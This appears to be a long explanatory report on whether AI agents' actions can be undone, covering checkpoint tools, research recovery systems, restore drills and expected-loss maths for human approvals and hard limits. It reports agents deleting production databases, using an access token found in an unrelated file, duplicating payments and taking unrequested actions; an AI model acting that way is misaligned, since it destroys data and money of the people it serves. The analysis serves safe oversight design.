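A tool's label has to cover every use of the tool, but whether someone can undo a particular use depends on its arguments, the state of the system, who has authority to reverse it, and how much time has passed.

The arguments are the details that the agent supplies with a call. Depending on them, the same tool can delete the shop's orders or a disposable test table. Cursor, the company behind the programming tool that PocketOS used, gives the example of a command that runs a script, which looks the same whatever the script does. Cursor's safety checker can therefore read the script before deciding. Waghmare and Sufi's program also considers arguments, using 58 rules that lower a tool's class for specific harmless uses. They warn against simple shortcuts, because a database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can still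 call a function that changes something.

The state of the system includes whatever the undo relies on, such as backups. Zhai and colleagues give deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action, so the same deletion would belong to a different class if a backup existed. But they classify each tool before the agent starts work. If the backups stopped working on Tuesday, a label assigned on Monday would be wrong even though the tool had not changed.

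Authority matters because the person who needs data restored may not be able to restore it, even if someone else can. Railway could restore PocketOS's deleted volume, but neither the agent nor Crane could. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, that makes the deletion hard to recover rather than restorable. Before Railway found its off-site copy, Crane would have had good reason to call the deletion irreversible.

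Time limits can change the answer without anybody doing anything, as with Railway's 48-hour undo button and the travel agency's hotel booking.

A program can sometimes check just before a call whether the action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's program can treat an edit as restorable only if another program confirms that it has saved a copy, and otherwise puts the edit in the stricter class. According to Model Context Protocol, the group working on MCP's hints is considering whether a program should work out some of them at the time of the call. But a label that is correct when the agent acts can be wrong ten minutes later if a colleague has edited the same file.

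## Do checkpoint and undo tools built for agents work?

If people can't reliably predict which actions will be reversible, they can save enough information beforehand to undo the agent's actions. Some programming agents already save checkpoints, and researchers have built more ambitious systems. In tests, going back to a checkpoint has helped agents finish more tasks. But checkpoints mostly restore files, and they can't reverse a payment or message that has reached another company's system.

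### What a Claude Code checkpoint restores

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each message from the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both to that point. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. After that, restoring the files can fail.

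The checkpoints cover only changes that Claude makes with its own file-editing tools. They leave out:

- files changed by shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can move or delete any number of files
- most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for part of a task
- most changes that people or other sessions make in the meantime
- linked files, which share their contents with a file stored elsewhere or merely point to it.

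Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents has the same gap for shell commands.

Suppose a developer at the imaginary shop asks Claude Code to rename the "total" column in the orders table to "amount", then changes their mind and restores both the code and the conversation.

| What Claude did | After the restore |
|---|---|
| Edited three program files to use the new name | The files use the old name again |
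| Ran a shell command that deleted an old script | The script is still missing |
| Ran a shell command that renamed the database column | The column still has the new name |
| Had a subagent update the tests in the background | The tests still expect the new name |
| Ran a shell command that notified the warehouse's system | The warehouse still has the notice |

The program queries a column called "total", which no longer exists, so the orders page stops working. Before the restore, the program and the database at least matched. The same problem occurs when someone goes back to an old software version after the new one has changed the stored data. It may be harder to diagnose here, because the restored conversation no longer includes the commands that Claude ran.

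When Claude Code skips linked files, it warns the user and reports how many it skipped. The documentation describes no such warning for changes made by shell commands. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history. Git could restore the deleted script if somebody had committed it, but it couldn't rename the database column.

File checkpoints would not have recovered the lost data in any of the four cases where agents destroyed databases, because the agents did the damage through commands to databases and cloud services. Replit's rollback did help SaaStr, because it covered the database as well as the program. How much a product can restore therefore depends largely on which systems its maker controls.

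### Acting first and checking afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to rely on undo instead of approvals. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check the code before it runs. Their program, GoEX, would let the agent act, show the user the result, and offer to undo the action. If an action could not be undone, the program would limit the damage by restricting what the agent could access.

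GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. It can leave the change as an unfinished transaction until the user accepts it. Until then, the user can always cancel, but other people may have to wait. Or it can apply the change at once and have a language model write a command to reverse it. This lets other people keep working, but the command may be wrong.

GoEX can test the reversing command on a small imitation of the database, but the language model creates both, so the same error could affect the command and the test. For example, if deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders, and the model leaves the orders out of the command and the imitation, the test will pass even though the command won't restore them.

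For services such as Slack, a workplace messaging system, GoEX looks for a reversing action in a table. If there is none, it asks the model to suggest one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model's suggestion may be wrong, but want this to happen at most once for each kind of action. One such failure may be tolerable for a chat message, but not for the only copy of the shop's orders.

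GoEX's damage limits were crude. It searched the user's request for the name of a service and released only that service's password. An agent asked to send a Slack message could not reach the user's bank, but it could still send the wrong message. Patil and colleagues reported no experiments, so GoEX is an early design for this approach, not evidence that it works.

### Reversing a series of steps

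*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the database idea of sagas to groups of agents. It pairs each step with a compensating action and records the dependencies between steps. In the paper's travel example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the first hotel and the outward flight, in that order, and then revises the plan.

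Experiments in March 2025 compared SagaLLM with four language models on four scheduling problems, without making any real bookings. Two of the problems included a sudden disruption. In one of these, friends had to collect people from an airport before a wedding, and an accident at 1:00 tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original plan.

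Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM avoided this kind of mistake by keeping a permanent record of what had already happened. Such a record also helps with undo, since an agent can't cancel a booking it has no record of making. But Chang and Geng discuss individual plans and give no success rates. OpenAI's o1 also found a workable plan after the accident. The experiments don't show how often a compensating action would fail.

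Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach alongside POLAR, their own system for checking reversibility, on simulated customer service tasks. Compared with no safeguard, the simplified version raised the average task score in seven of 18 combinations of model and task type and lowered it in the other 11. It may not represent SagaLLM well, and the scores measure completed tasks, not successful reversals. Still, the results suggest that adding compensating actions doesn't reliably improve an agent's task performance.

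STRATUS, another system Kang and colleagues describe, is for agents that repair faults. It groups repairs into short sequences and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps the actions taken in a stack, a list from which it removes the latest action first. The system keeps or reverses each sequence based on a measure of how serious the fault is.

Suppose an agent at the shop attempts a repair by changing a setting and then restarting a server, and the share of failed orders rises from 5% to 9%. The undo agent would deal with the restart first and then put the old setting back. This could stop a bad repair early, but only if the share of failed orders reflects the damage before the system decides to keep the repair. The faulty Azure Front Door settings passed every check before they crashed the servers, so a similar fault could appear after that decision.

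Some good repairs also make things worse at first. To end an overload, engineers may have to turn customers away for a few minutes, which increases the number of failed requests. If the system measured the fault during those minutes, it could reverse the repair before the overload ended.

### Going back without repeating the mistake

If a system restores both the files and the agent's conversation, the agent may make the same mistake again. This was the likely outcome in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed. Two systems from 2026 try to prevent this by restoring the agent's environment while keeping notes on what the agent learned.

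Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. Each time the language model is about to choose its next step, the system saves the conversation and any changes to files in the working folder.
2. When the agent judges that it can't make further progress, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list of summaries.
3. The agent writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which explanation of a bug turned out to be wrong.
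4. The system restores the files and conversation, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. The run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row. Agents that simply continued after a failure completed 62.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

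With both models, AgentRewind had a higher final success rate than continuing, restarting the task with notes from earlier attempts, or having another model block unsafe steps. With GPT-5.4, blocking unsafe steps did much worse than the other methods. Agents that just continued stopped improving first, which suggests that going back helps most once an agent is stuck.

This is good evidence that undo can make agents more productive, but it measures completed tasks, not failed restores. A restore that missed a file would affect the results only if it caused the agent to fail a requirement. The system restores only the working folder, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

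AgentRewind also relies on the agent to notice that it should go back. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence of the agent's error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those 68. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but never fully removed the error. These figures exclude runs in which an agent corrected itself and succeeded, so they make agents look worse at recovery than they are.

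Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, add a reviewer, which is another call to a language model. It examines the work when the agent asks to go back, and also at intervals. After each review that lets the agent continue, the reviewer gives an urgency score between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next review:

next interval = shortest + (1 − urgency) × (longest − shortest)

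If the shortest interval is 5 steps and the longest is 25, an urgency of 0.75 gives an interval of 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 10 steps. An agent that seems to be in trouble therefore gets reviewed sooner.

If the reviewer decides to go back, the system first identifies the part of the work that probably caused the problem. It then looks within that part for the latest checkpoint without the cause, to preserve as much good work as possible. It also separates lasting knowledge from facts that the restore has made false. An agent that found a locked door and picked up a key can keep the fact that the door is locked, but must not assume it still has the key.

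Yu and colleagues call this rollback-induced reflection. In tests with several models on three sets of long tasks, it raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. They also prove that the best possible policy for their system does at least as well as the best policy for systems with fewer recovery options, but this follows from having more options and doesn't show that the reviewer chooses well.

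### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Restoring an agent's conversation can cause a new mistake. Suppose the shop's agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, refunds a customer $40 at 10:01, and damages a file at 10:02. The operators restore the agent to 10:00. Its conversation now contains the refund request but no record of the refund, so it refunds another $40.

A security analysis of five agent frameworks, which Wang and colleagues cite, demonstrated that this kind of double payment can happen. AgentRewind doesn't repeat actions taken before the checkpoint, because it restores their results from a log. But if the agent paid somebody after the checkpoint, its own note may be the only thing that prevents a second payment.

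Even without a restore, an agent can repeat an action if it doesn't learn that the first attempt worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated business services. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, to separate poor recovery from an inability to do the task. In the main test, the service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived.

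Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks when no fault occurred. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials that they could otherwise complete. With simple retrying, the action took effect more than once in 53% of all trials. Newer commercial models also duplicated actions, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of trials and GLM-5.2 in 51%. Wang and colleagues cite another benchmark, LIMBO, in which leading models repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes.

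The usual remedy is to put a reference number on each request so that the service can ignore repeats. In UndoBench's main test, this reduced duplicates only from 53% to 45% of trials, because only three of the 12 tasks used a service that checked the numbers. Sah and colleagues then made the services in all 12 tasks check them and retested the two commercial models without changing the agents. The agents made no duplicates and recovered in 97% of the trials that they could complete without a fault.

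The results also depended on when the fault occurred. The table shows how often the commercial models recovered in four tasks where Sah and colleagues could test all three timings. It includes only trials that the agents could complete without a fault.

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault during the change | Confirmation lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a reference number | 77% | 0% | 46% |
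| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking first helped a lot when the change was complete, but much less when it was half finished, working for only one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that a new version of a service was already in place. In another task, an interrupted Git command had left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the agent had no way to deal with it.

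UndoBench provides little evidence on undo, despite its name. Sah and colleagues left out checkpoints because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service. They left out compensating actions, which reverse earlier ones, because the agents had none prepared in advance. Both reasons also apply to many real services.

Reference numbers are also less reliable after a restore. An ordinary program sends the same request again, but a language model writes a new one, which may differ slightly. If the system calculates the number from the request's contents, "refund for late delivery" and "late delivery refund" get different numbers, and the customer receives both refunds. Conversely, Sah and colleagues assume that identical requests within a task are repeats, so a customer owed two identical vouchers would get only one.

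### Keeping a record that survives the restore

ACRFence, a 2026 prototype described by Wang and colleagues, logs irreversible effects to deal with repeated actions. After a restore, it uses the log to choose between "replay" and "fork". A replay gives the agent the recorded result of the original action without performing the action again. A fork treats what the agent does next as separate from the original course of action.

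At the shop, the log would contain the $40 refund from 10:01. When the restored agent requested the refund again, the system could return the original confirmation, and the agent would move on without paying twice. If the refund was a mistake, the log would not reverse it, and the customer would keep the $40.

The log is useful only if it includes every effect that matters. Somebody has to identify which effects are irreversible, and labels for agents' tools are often inconsistent about this. The log also can't show whether a payment request that got no reply went through. The system has to ask the payment company, which may not provide a way to check. The evidence for ACRFence is the prototype and demonstrations of the problem, which are not enough to estimate how often ACRFence would fail in ordinary use.

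Wang and colleagues compared ACRFence with several other recovery systems from 2026 and concluded that all of them depend on the outside provider once an effect has left the agent's system. One, Cordon, holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before release. It can cancel actions still in the outbox, as the shop could have done by holding its refunds for half an hour, but not those it has already sent. Another, Planarian, restores local data from a snapshot and runs compensating actions for remote changes, so it can reverse those changes only if compensating actions exist and work.

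Better agent software can't remove this dependence on outside providers. A hotel decides whether to accept a cancellation, and a cloud company decides how long to keep a deleted disk. The same undo tool could therefore recover everything with one provider and nothing with another.

### Has anyone measured failed undos in real use?

None of these evaluations measured how often undo fails in production. Chang and Geng tested plans, Zhuang and colleagues tested engineering tasks in a restorable folder, and Sah and colleagues used imitation services. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied also came from test environments, and in 92 of the 95 runs no agent touched a shared or outside system. Their estimate of how often restoring an agent's own state would be enough is therefore weak evidence about agents that send emails or move money.

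*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. It found much more work on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling or recovering it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The review doesn't claim to cover the whole field, and companies may have working tools despite the shortage of research. But that shortage helps to explain why there is so little evidence about how well the tools work.

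The makers of agent products could collect this evidence more easily. They could count how often users go back to a checkpoint and how often the restore fails or skips files. Those counts would not include cases like that of the developer at the shop, whose files were restored correctly but whose database column kept its new name. To find such cases, someone would have to list everything the agent changed and check each item after the restore.

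## How does an undo that sometimes fails change what an agent should be allowed to do?

Companies have no published failure rate for undo to guide them when they decide which actions their agents may take on their own. A short calculation shows how much that decision depends on the failure rate, and how much evidence a company would need before relying on a low rate.

Common rules for when an agent must ask a person before acting don't account for how often an undo fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule: the agent asks if it is unsure that an action will succeed, if the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. This rule treats an action whose undo fails half the time the same as one whose undo always works, as long as neither is on the list.

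### The expected loss from one action

The calculation needs four numbers:

- *q* is the chance that an action is a harmful mistake.
- *f* is the undo failure rate.
- *C* is the cost of a mistake that somebody successfully undoes, such as staff time and lost sales during the recovery.
- *L* is the loss if the undo fails.

A mistake costs *C* with probability 1 − *f* and *L* with probability *f*, so the expected loss per action is

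q × [(1 − f) × C + f × L]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the imaginary shop's agent makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 actions. Each mistake costs $500 if the undo works and $1,000,000 if it fails.

| Undo failure rate | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.05 |
| 1% | $1.05 |
| 10% | About $10.05 |
| One third | About $33 |

If 1% of undos fail, those failures account for about 95% of the expected loss. They already account for half of it when the failure rate *f* is about *C* / *L*, which here is one in 2,000. The claim that reversible mistakes do little damage therefore depends much more on how often the undo fails than on how much is lost when it works.

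Real recoveries are often partial, as GitLab's was. A company can allow for this by using an average loss for *L*, or by splitting *f* across several outcomes with different losses.

### When is it worth asking a person?

Suppose an approval costs *a* and catches a share *k* of mistakes. It pays for itself when *k* times the expected loss exceeds *a*. If an approval costs $2 and catches 80% of mistakes, the expected loss must exceed $2.50. In terms of the undo failure rate, approval pays when

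f > [a / (k × q) − C] / (L − C) = (25,000 − 500) / (1,000,000 − 500) ≈ 2.5%

The evidence on restores after ordinary mistakes is consistent with failure rates from a few percent to about a third, and almost all of that range is above 2.5%. With these inputs, a company that doesn't know its own failure rate should have the agent ask before acting.

But 80% is probably too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

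People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 34 participants from outside the software industry approved or refused every action of a simulated personal assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. The requests were in plain language, and some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were fairly harmless. 22 of the 34 participants refused to let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

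| Share of mistakes that approval catches | Basis | Approval pays if *f* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Illustration | 2.5% |
| 59.6% | Yan | 3.3% |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 14.7% |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | 40% |

The threshold rises in the last rows because the approval is worth less. The action is as dangerous as before, so the higher threshold doesn't justify more autonomy. If *f* is 10% and reviewers catch 13.6% of mistakes, an approval isn't worth its $2 cost, but letting the agent act alone still costs about $10 per action on average. If the action brings the shop less than that, the agent shouldn't take it at all.

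Cheaper approvals also tend to catch fewer mistakes. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which comes to $0.13 at $60 an hour. Even if an approval at that price caught only 13.6% of mistakes, it would be worth its cost at any failure rate above about 0.9%, although most of the expected loss would remain. These figures exclude the time the agent spends waiting and the reviewer's lost concentration.

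Adding an automated check can change the result more than finding a better reviewer. Claude Code's check blocked 89% of the commands that Anthropic's testers saw. At one cent per check, it would pay for itself in the shop's example even if undo always worked. A typical reviewer would add little after that check, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands it had missed. At that refusal rate, a reviewer would save the shop about $0.57 per action even if every undo failed, which is less than the $2 cost of the review.

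Anthropic makes the check. Its testers had nothing of their own at stake, so an engineer responsible for the shop's database might well do better. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The calculation also leaves out harmless actions that the check blocks.

Yan's results do not support the idea that people review approval requests more carefully when they see fewer of them. Another group set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. This group approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is uneven because participants who had banned a kind of action never saw requests for it. Even counting those automatic refusals, the group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested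 actions.

A simulation suggests that it helps to choose the check according to how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for deciding whether an agent should act directly, check its work, try the action in an isolated copy, or ask a person. A rule based only on how likely the agent was to be wrong allowed serious harm in 14.8% of tasks. The paper's own rule, which also considered the consequences, allowed it in 7.0% with the same amount of computing. When that rule could only call for a second check, whether or not the action was reversible, the figure rose to 15.5%.

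The simulation assumed that the program knew how reversible each action was and that human approval removed 96% of errors. The experiments with real reviewers suggest that 96% is far too high. The ranking of the rules may still hold, but the simulation's percentages don't predict how often agents would do harm in practice.

### How many restore drills are enough?

If every drill succeeds, the company has observed no failures, but *f* might still be well above zero. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the resulting bound, which doctors use when a small trial finds no side effects:

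highest plausible f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

After twelve clean drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%. Showing that the rate is below 2.5% takes about 120 clean drills, or ten years of monthly ones. If one drill fails, the company needs about 190 in total to support the same claim.

The drills also have to be independent. If staff load the same backup file 120 times, they learn little more than they would from loading it once. Restoring 120 different databases is better evidence, but a fault in their shared backup tool could still make every restore fail next month. Running 120 monthly drills also takes ten years, and by then the company has probably replaced much of the system it first tested.

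How thoroughly staff check each restored copy matters as much as how many drills they run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects doesn't prove a treatment safe, and asks how hard the researchers looked. If the shop's staff confirm only that the orders table opens, they will count a restore as a success even when a week of orders is missing.

### How often must staff test for silent failures?

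The 3/*n* bound assumes that restores fail independently, but a silent failure lasts until somebody finds it. Safety engineers have long dealt with the same problem in equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a shutoff valve.

Suppose the shop's backup breaks silently at an average rate of *r* times a year, staff test it every *T* years, and they immediately repair whatever they find. At time *t* after a test, the chance that it has already broken is 1 − e^(−rt). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average this chance over the whole interval between tests. The result is the chance that the backup is broken at a random moment when the shop needs it:

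f = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT) ≈ rT / 2

The approximation works when *rT* is small. A fault that appears at a random moment between two tests lasts half the interval on average, so the result is half of *rT*. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes this shorter formula from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems.

If the backup breaks once every two years on average, the exact formula gives these results for the shop:

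| Time between tests | Chance that the backup is broken when needed | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% | $0.53 |
| One month | 2% | $2.10 |
| Three months | 6% | $6.04 |
| One year | 21% | $21.35 |

At the earlier approval cost of $2, the threshold is a failure rate of about 2.5%. Monthly tests keep the rate just below that if silent failures are the only problem. With yearly tests, the exact formula gives 21%, while the short formula gives 25%. If a company never tests, the interval grows without limit and the exact formula's result approaches 100%.

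The model assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls this a useful approximation for random hardware faults. It probably suits backups less well, because they tend to break when something changes. An upgrade can suddenly cause a version mismatch like GitLab's, so testing backups right after an upgrade is more useful than testing them when nothing has changed.

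HSE also limits the formula to equipment that people need no more than about once a year. In the shop's example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would make one harmful mistake a day, and the first failed undo would alert staff to the broken backup. If they repaired it at once, about one undo in 730 (0.14%) would fail, or one every two years, but the shop would discover each fault only by losing $1,000,000.

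Drills are usually easier than emergencies, so they can miss faults that matter in an emergency. In an example from HSE, operators fully test a valve only every four years, when the plant shuts down, and the chance that it fails when needed is 3.2%. If they also move the valve partway every three months, the chance falls to 1.5%. Moving it partway every hour would barely help further, because the partial test can't reveal some of the faults, and these alone contribute 1.4%.

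The shop could be in the same position. Suppose its backup develops 0.5 faults a year, of which 0.4 show up when staff load the file. The other 0.1 appear only in a full rehearsal, where staff merge old orders into a database that customers are still using. With monthly loading tests and a yearly rehearsal, the short formula gives

0.4 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.1 × 1 / 2 ≈ 1.7% + 5% = 6.7%

Loading the file every day instead would lower this only to about 5.1%. The shop would still be at twice the 2.5% threshold, however impressive its long record of clean daily tests looked.

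### Mistakes that also disable the undo

Ordinary drills also miss shared causes, such as the deletion at PocketOS that took the visible backups with it. If *f₀* is the failure rate in drills and *c* is the share of mistakes that also disable the undo, then

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × c

If 1% of drills fail and 10% of mistakes also disable the undo, *f* is 10.9%, and the shop's expected loss rises from $1.05 to about $10.94 per action. Even if no drills failed, *f* would still be 10%. With 1% of drills failing, the shop would have to keep *c* under about 1.5% to stay below the approval threshold.

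Engineers see the same effect with spare equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system with three identical parts that works if any two of them work. If 10% of hidden failures strike all the parts together, those failures account for about 87% of the chance that the system fails when needed, because extra copies protect well against separate faults.

Shared causes removed the owner's visible backups in two of the four detailed agent cases, but published cases are too selective to estimate *c* from. A company can get a better idea of its own *c* by listing the accounts and commands its agent can use and checking which of them can also reach the backups. PocketOS's list would have had to include the token stored in an unrelated file.

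### Where an average misleads

Zhang, Shen and colleagues point out that expected losses add up across actions even when the mistakes are related. But related mistakes can raise *f*. Suppose the shop's agents make 100 mistakes in 100 days, and staff can undo up to 20 a day. If the mistakes come one at a time and 1% of undos fail, the shop suffers one permanent loss on average. If a faulty model update causes all 100 on the same afternoon, and each becomes permanent after a day, staff may save only 20, which raises the failure rate from 1% to 80%. Atlassian had a similar problem in 2022, when it knew how to restore one site but had to restore 883.

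Copies of one agent are especially likely to fail together because they share a model and often the same instructions. A company that estimates *f* from isolated incidents will miss this tendency.

A company can also risk bankruptcy even when its expected loss is smaller than its reserves. At 1,000 actions a day and an undo failure rate of 1%, the shop's expected loss is about $383,000 a year. In any given year, it has about a 69% chance of no permanent loss, in which case mistakes cost it only about $18,000, and a 31% chance of losing at least $1,000,000. If it has $800,000 in reserve, it therefore has about a 31% chance of going bankrupt each year.

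Insurers deal with this by giving large losses extra weight. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a price for each action, equal to the difference between its risk and that of a safer substitute, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. One way to calculate the risk is

s × ln(average of e^(loss / s))

where *s* is a sum of money that expresses how much the company can bear. A smaller *s* makes large losses count for more. With an undo failure rate of 1%, each of the shop's actions has an average loss of $1.05. The formula prices the action at about $30 if *s* is $200,000, and at about $2,180 if *s* is $100,000. Halving *s* multiplies the price by more than 70, so the result depends heavily on a judgement that no restore drill can inform.

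Chen would also give an agent a risk budget. Before each action, a program makes a cautious estimate of how much of the budget the action will use, and lets the agent proceed only if enough remains. If budget use depends on the total amount at risk, an agent can't avoid the limit by deleting 1,000 records one at a time, because the small deletions together use as much of the budget as one large one. Chen proves that actual use will stay within the budget, with a chosen level of confidence, if the estimates are high enough. Meeting that condition again requires a reliable figure for *f*.

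A budget can also direct checks to the wrong actions. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues added one to their simulation, the share of tasks with serious harm rose from 7.0% to 11.8% for the same amount of computation. Once an agent had used up its budget, the program sent even low-risk actions for checking, which took effort away from checks that would have prevented more harm.

The chance of a mistake, *q*, is as uncertain as the undo failure rate. By the 3/*n* bound, someone would have to check about 30,000 actions and find them all harmless to show that *q* is below one in 10,000. If *q* were actually one in 1,000, the approval threshold would fall from 2.5% to 0.2%, and if it were one in 100,000, the threshold would rise to 25%. If *q* were above one in 200, approval would be worthwhile even with a perfect undo.

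Field data don't yet settle the matter. Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those with automated checks and 6.3% of those with manual approval. These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all actions, and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. An average across all kinds of work would probably also understate the rate of harm in repair work, where most of the known accidents happened.

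### The value of waiting

The expected-loss formula compares acting with not acting, but often the agent could also act later. Economists have studied this choice since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict an activity. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with a piece of land that its owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, so the owner keeps both choices open only by preserving the land for now. When the owner decides again later, they will know what the land is worth in its natural state.

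The same reasoning applies to deleting data. Suppose the shop's agent could save $1,000 in storage over the next ten months by deleting some old records. There is a 10% chance that a tax auditor will ask for the records within a month, in which case they will be worth $8,000 to the shop. Otherwise they are worth nothing. Waiting a month to delete them would reduce the saving by $100.

| Choice | Expected value |
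|---|---|
| Delete the records for good now | $1,000 |
| Keep them for good | 0.1 × $8,000 = $800 |
| Wait a month, then decide | 0.1 × $8,000 + 0.9 × $900 = $1,610 |
| Delete now and restore them if the auditor asks | $1,710 − $710 × *f* |

Someone who compared only the first two choices would delete the records. Waiting is worth $610 more, because the shop can then keep them if it needs them and delete them if it doesn't. This gain doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. In general, choosing after learning the facts is worth at least as much on average as choosing before:

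average of max(A, B) ≥ max(average of A, average of B)

In the last row of the table, the shop relies on undo to keep the choice open. If the restore always works and costs nothing, deleting now is the best choice, worth $1,710. If the restore never works, deleting now is worth $1,000, the same as a permanent deletion. Waiting is better once *f* exceeds about 14%. An undo therefore preserves an option only to the extent that it works, and the label "reversible" doesn't show what that extent is.

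*Metis AI* (2026) argues that the usual methods of AI design undervalue such options because they treat each decision as a single calculation. This is a fair criticism of a rule that ignores the option to wait, but not of using expected values. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that comparing acting now with waiting still uses expected values.

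Pausing an agent helps only if someone will review its proposal or receive new information in the meantime. Delay can also do damage, as the OECD notes about climate policy. Knight Capital was losing roughly $10 million a minute in 2012, so a program that could disconnect its router should not have waited for a committee's approval. Disconnecting the router was the safest first step, and it was also easy to reverse.

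### Should some actions be off limits whatever the numbers?

A hard limit forbids an agent from taking a certain action alone, even if the expected loss looks acceptable. The approval system described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies these bans first, then allows low-risk actions and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code's automated check also has a category of actions it should never approve, which includes sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

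The best argument for a hard limit is that nobody can gather the evidence needed to do without one. Suppose the shop could not survive a permanent loss and wants the chance of one to stay below 0.1% a year. At 1,000 actions a day, its agent makes 36.5 harmful mistakes a year. The undo failure rate would have to be below

0.001 / 36.5 ≈ 0.003%

By the 3/*n* bound, showing this takes about 110,000 clean drills. Even a company with excellent backups couldn't justify the permission through drills alone.

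A fixed ban is also harder to rationalize away. The people who estimate *q* and *f* are often the ones who want the agent to work faster, and a small change to either number can allow an action that would otherwise be refused. They may also count only their own losses. When PocketOS lost its database, the drivers who arrived to collect rental cars had no say in how much risk the company took.

Defenders of the expected-loss rule can reply that a hard limit needs estimates too, because somebody has to decide which actions to forbid. "Irreversible" isn't a precise enough test. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way. Taken literally, a ban on irreversible actions would stop an agent from sending a routine email, so the decision has to depend on how bad and how likely the loss is.

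Handing the action to a person doesn't remove the risk. If an engineer makes the same mistake as often as the agent, once in 10,000 attempts, and uses the same backups, the expected loss is unchanged and the shop also pays for the engineer's time. Limiting the agent reduces the risk only if the person is more careful, acts less often, or can make the undo more likely to work.

Users also switch off limits that get in their way too often. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. A long list of forbidden actions could therefore leave a company with less protection than a short one.

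These replies are reasons to avoid long lists, but they don't solve the problem of ruin. A short list could cover losses that the company couldn't survive or that would fall on people who never accepted the risk, and the expected-loss rule could handle everything else. For the shop, the list would include deleting the orders table with an account that can also delete its backups. The agent could still edit product descriptions on its own, even if 10% of undos failed. If a successful undo cost $5 and a failed one $2,000, the expected loss at the same rate of mistakes would be about two cents per edit.

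## Which arrangements make recovery dependable enough for more autonomy?

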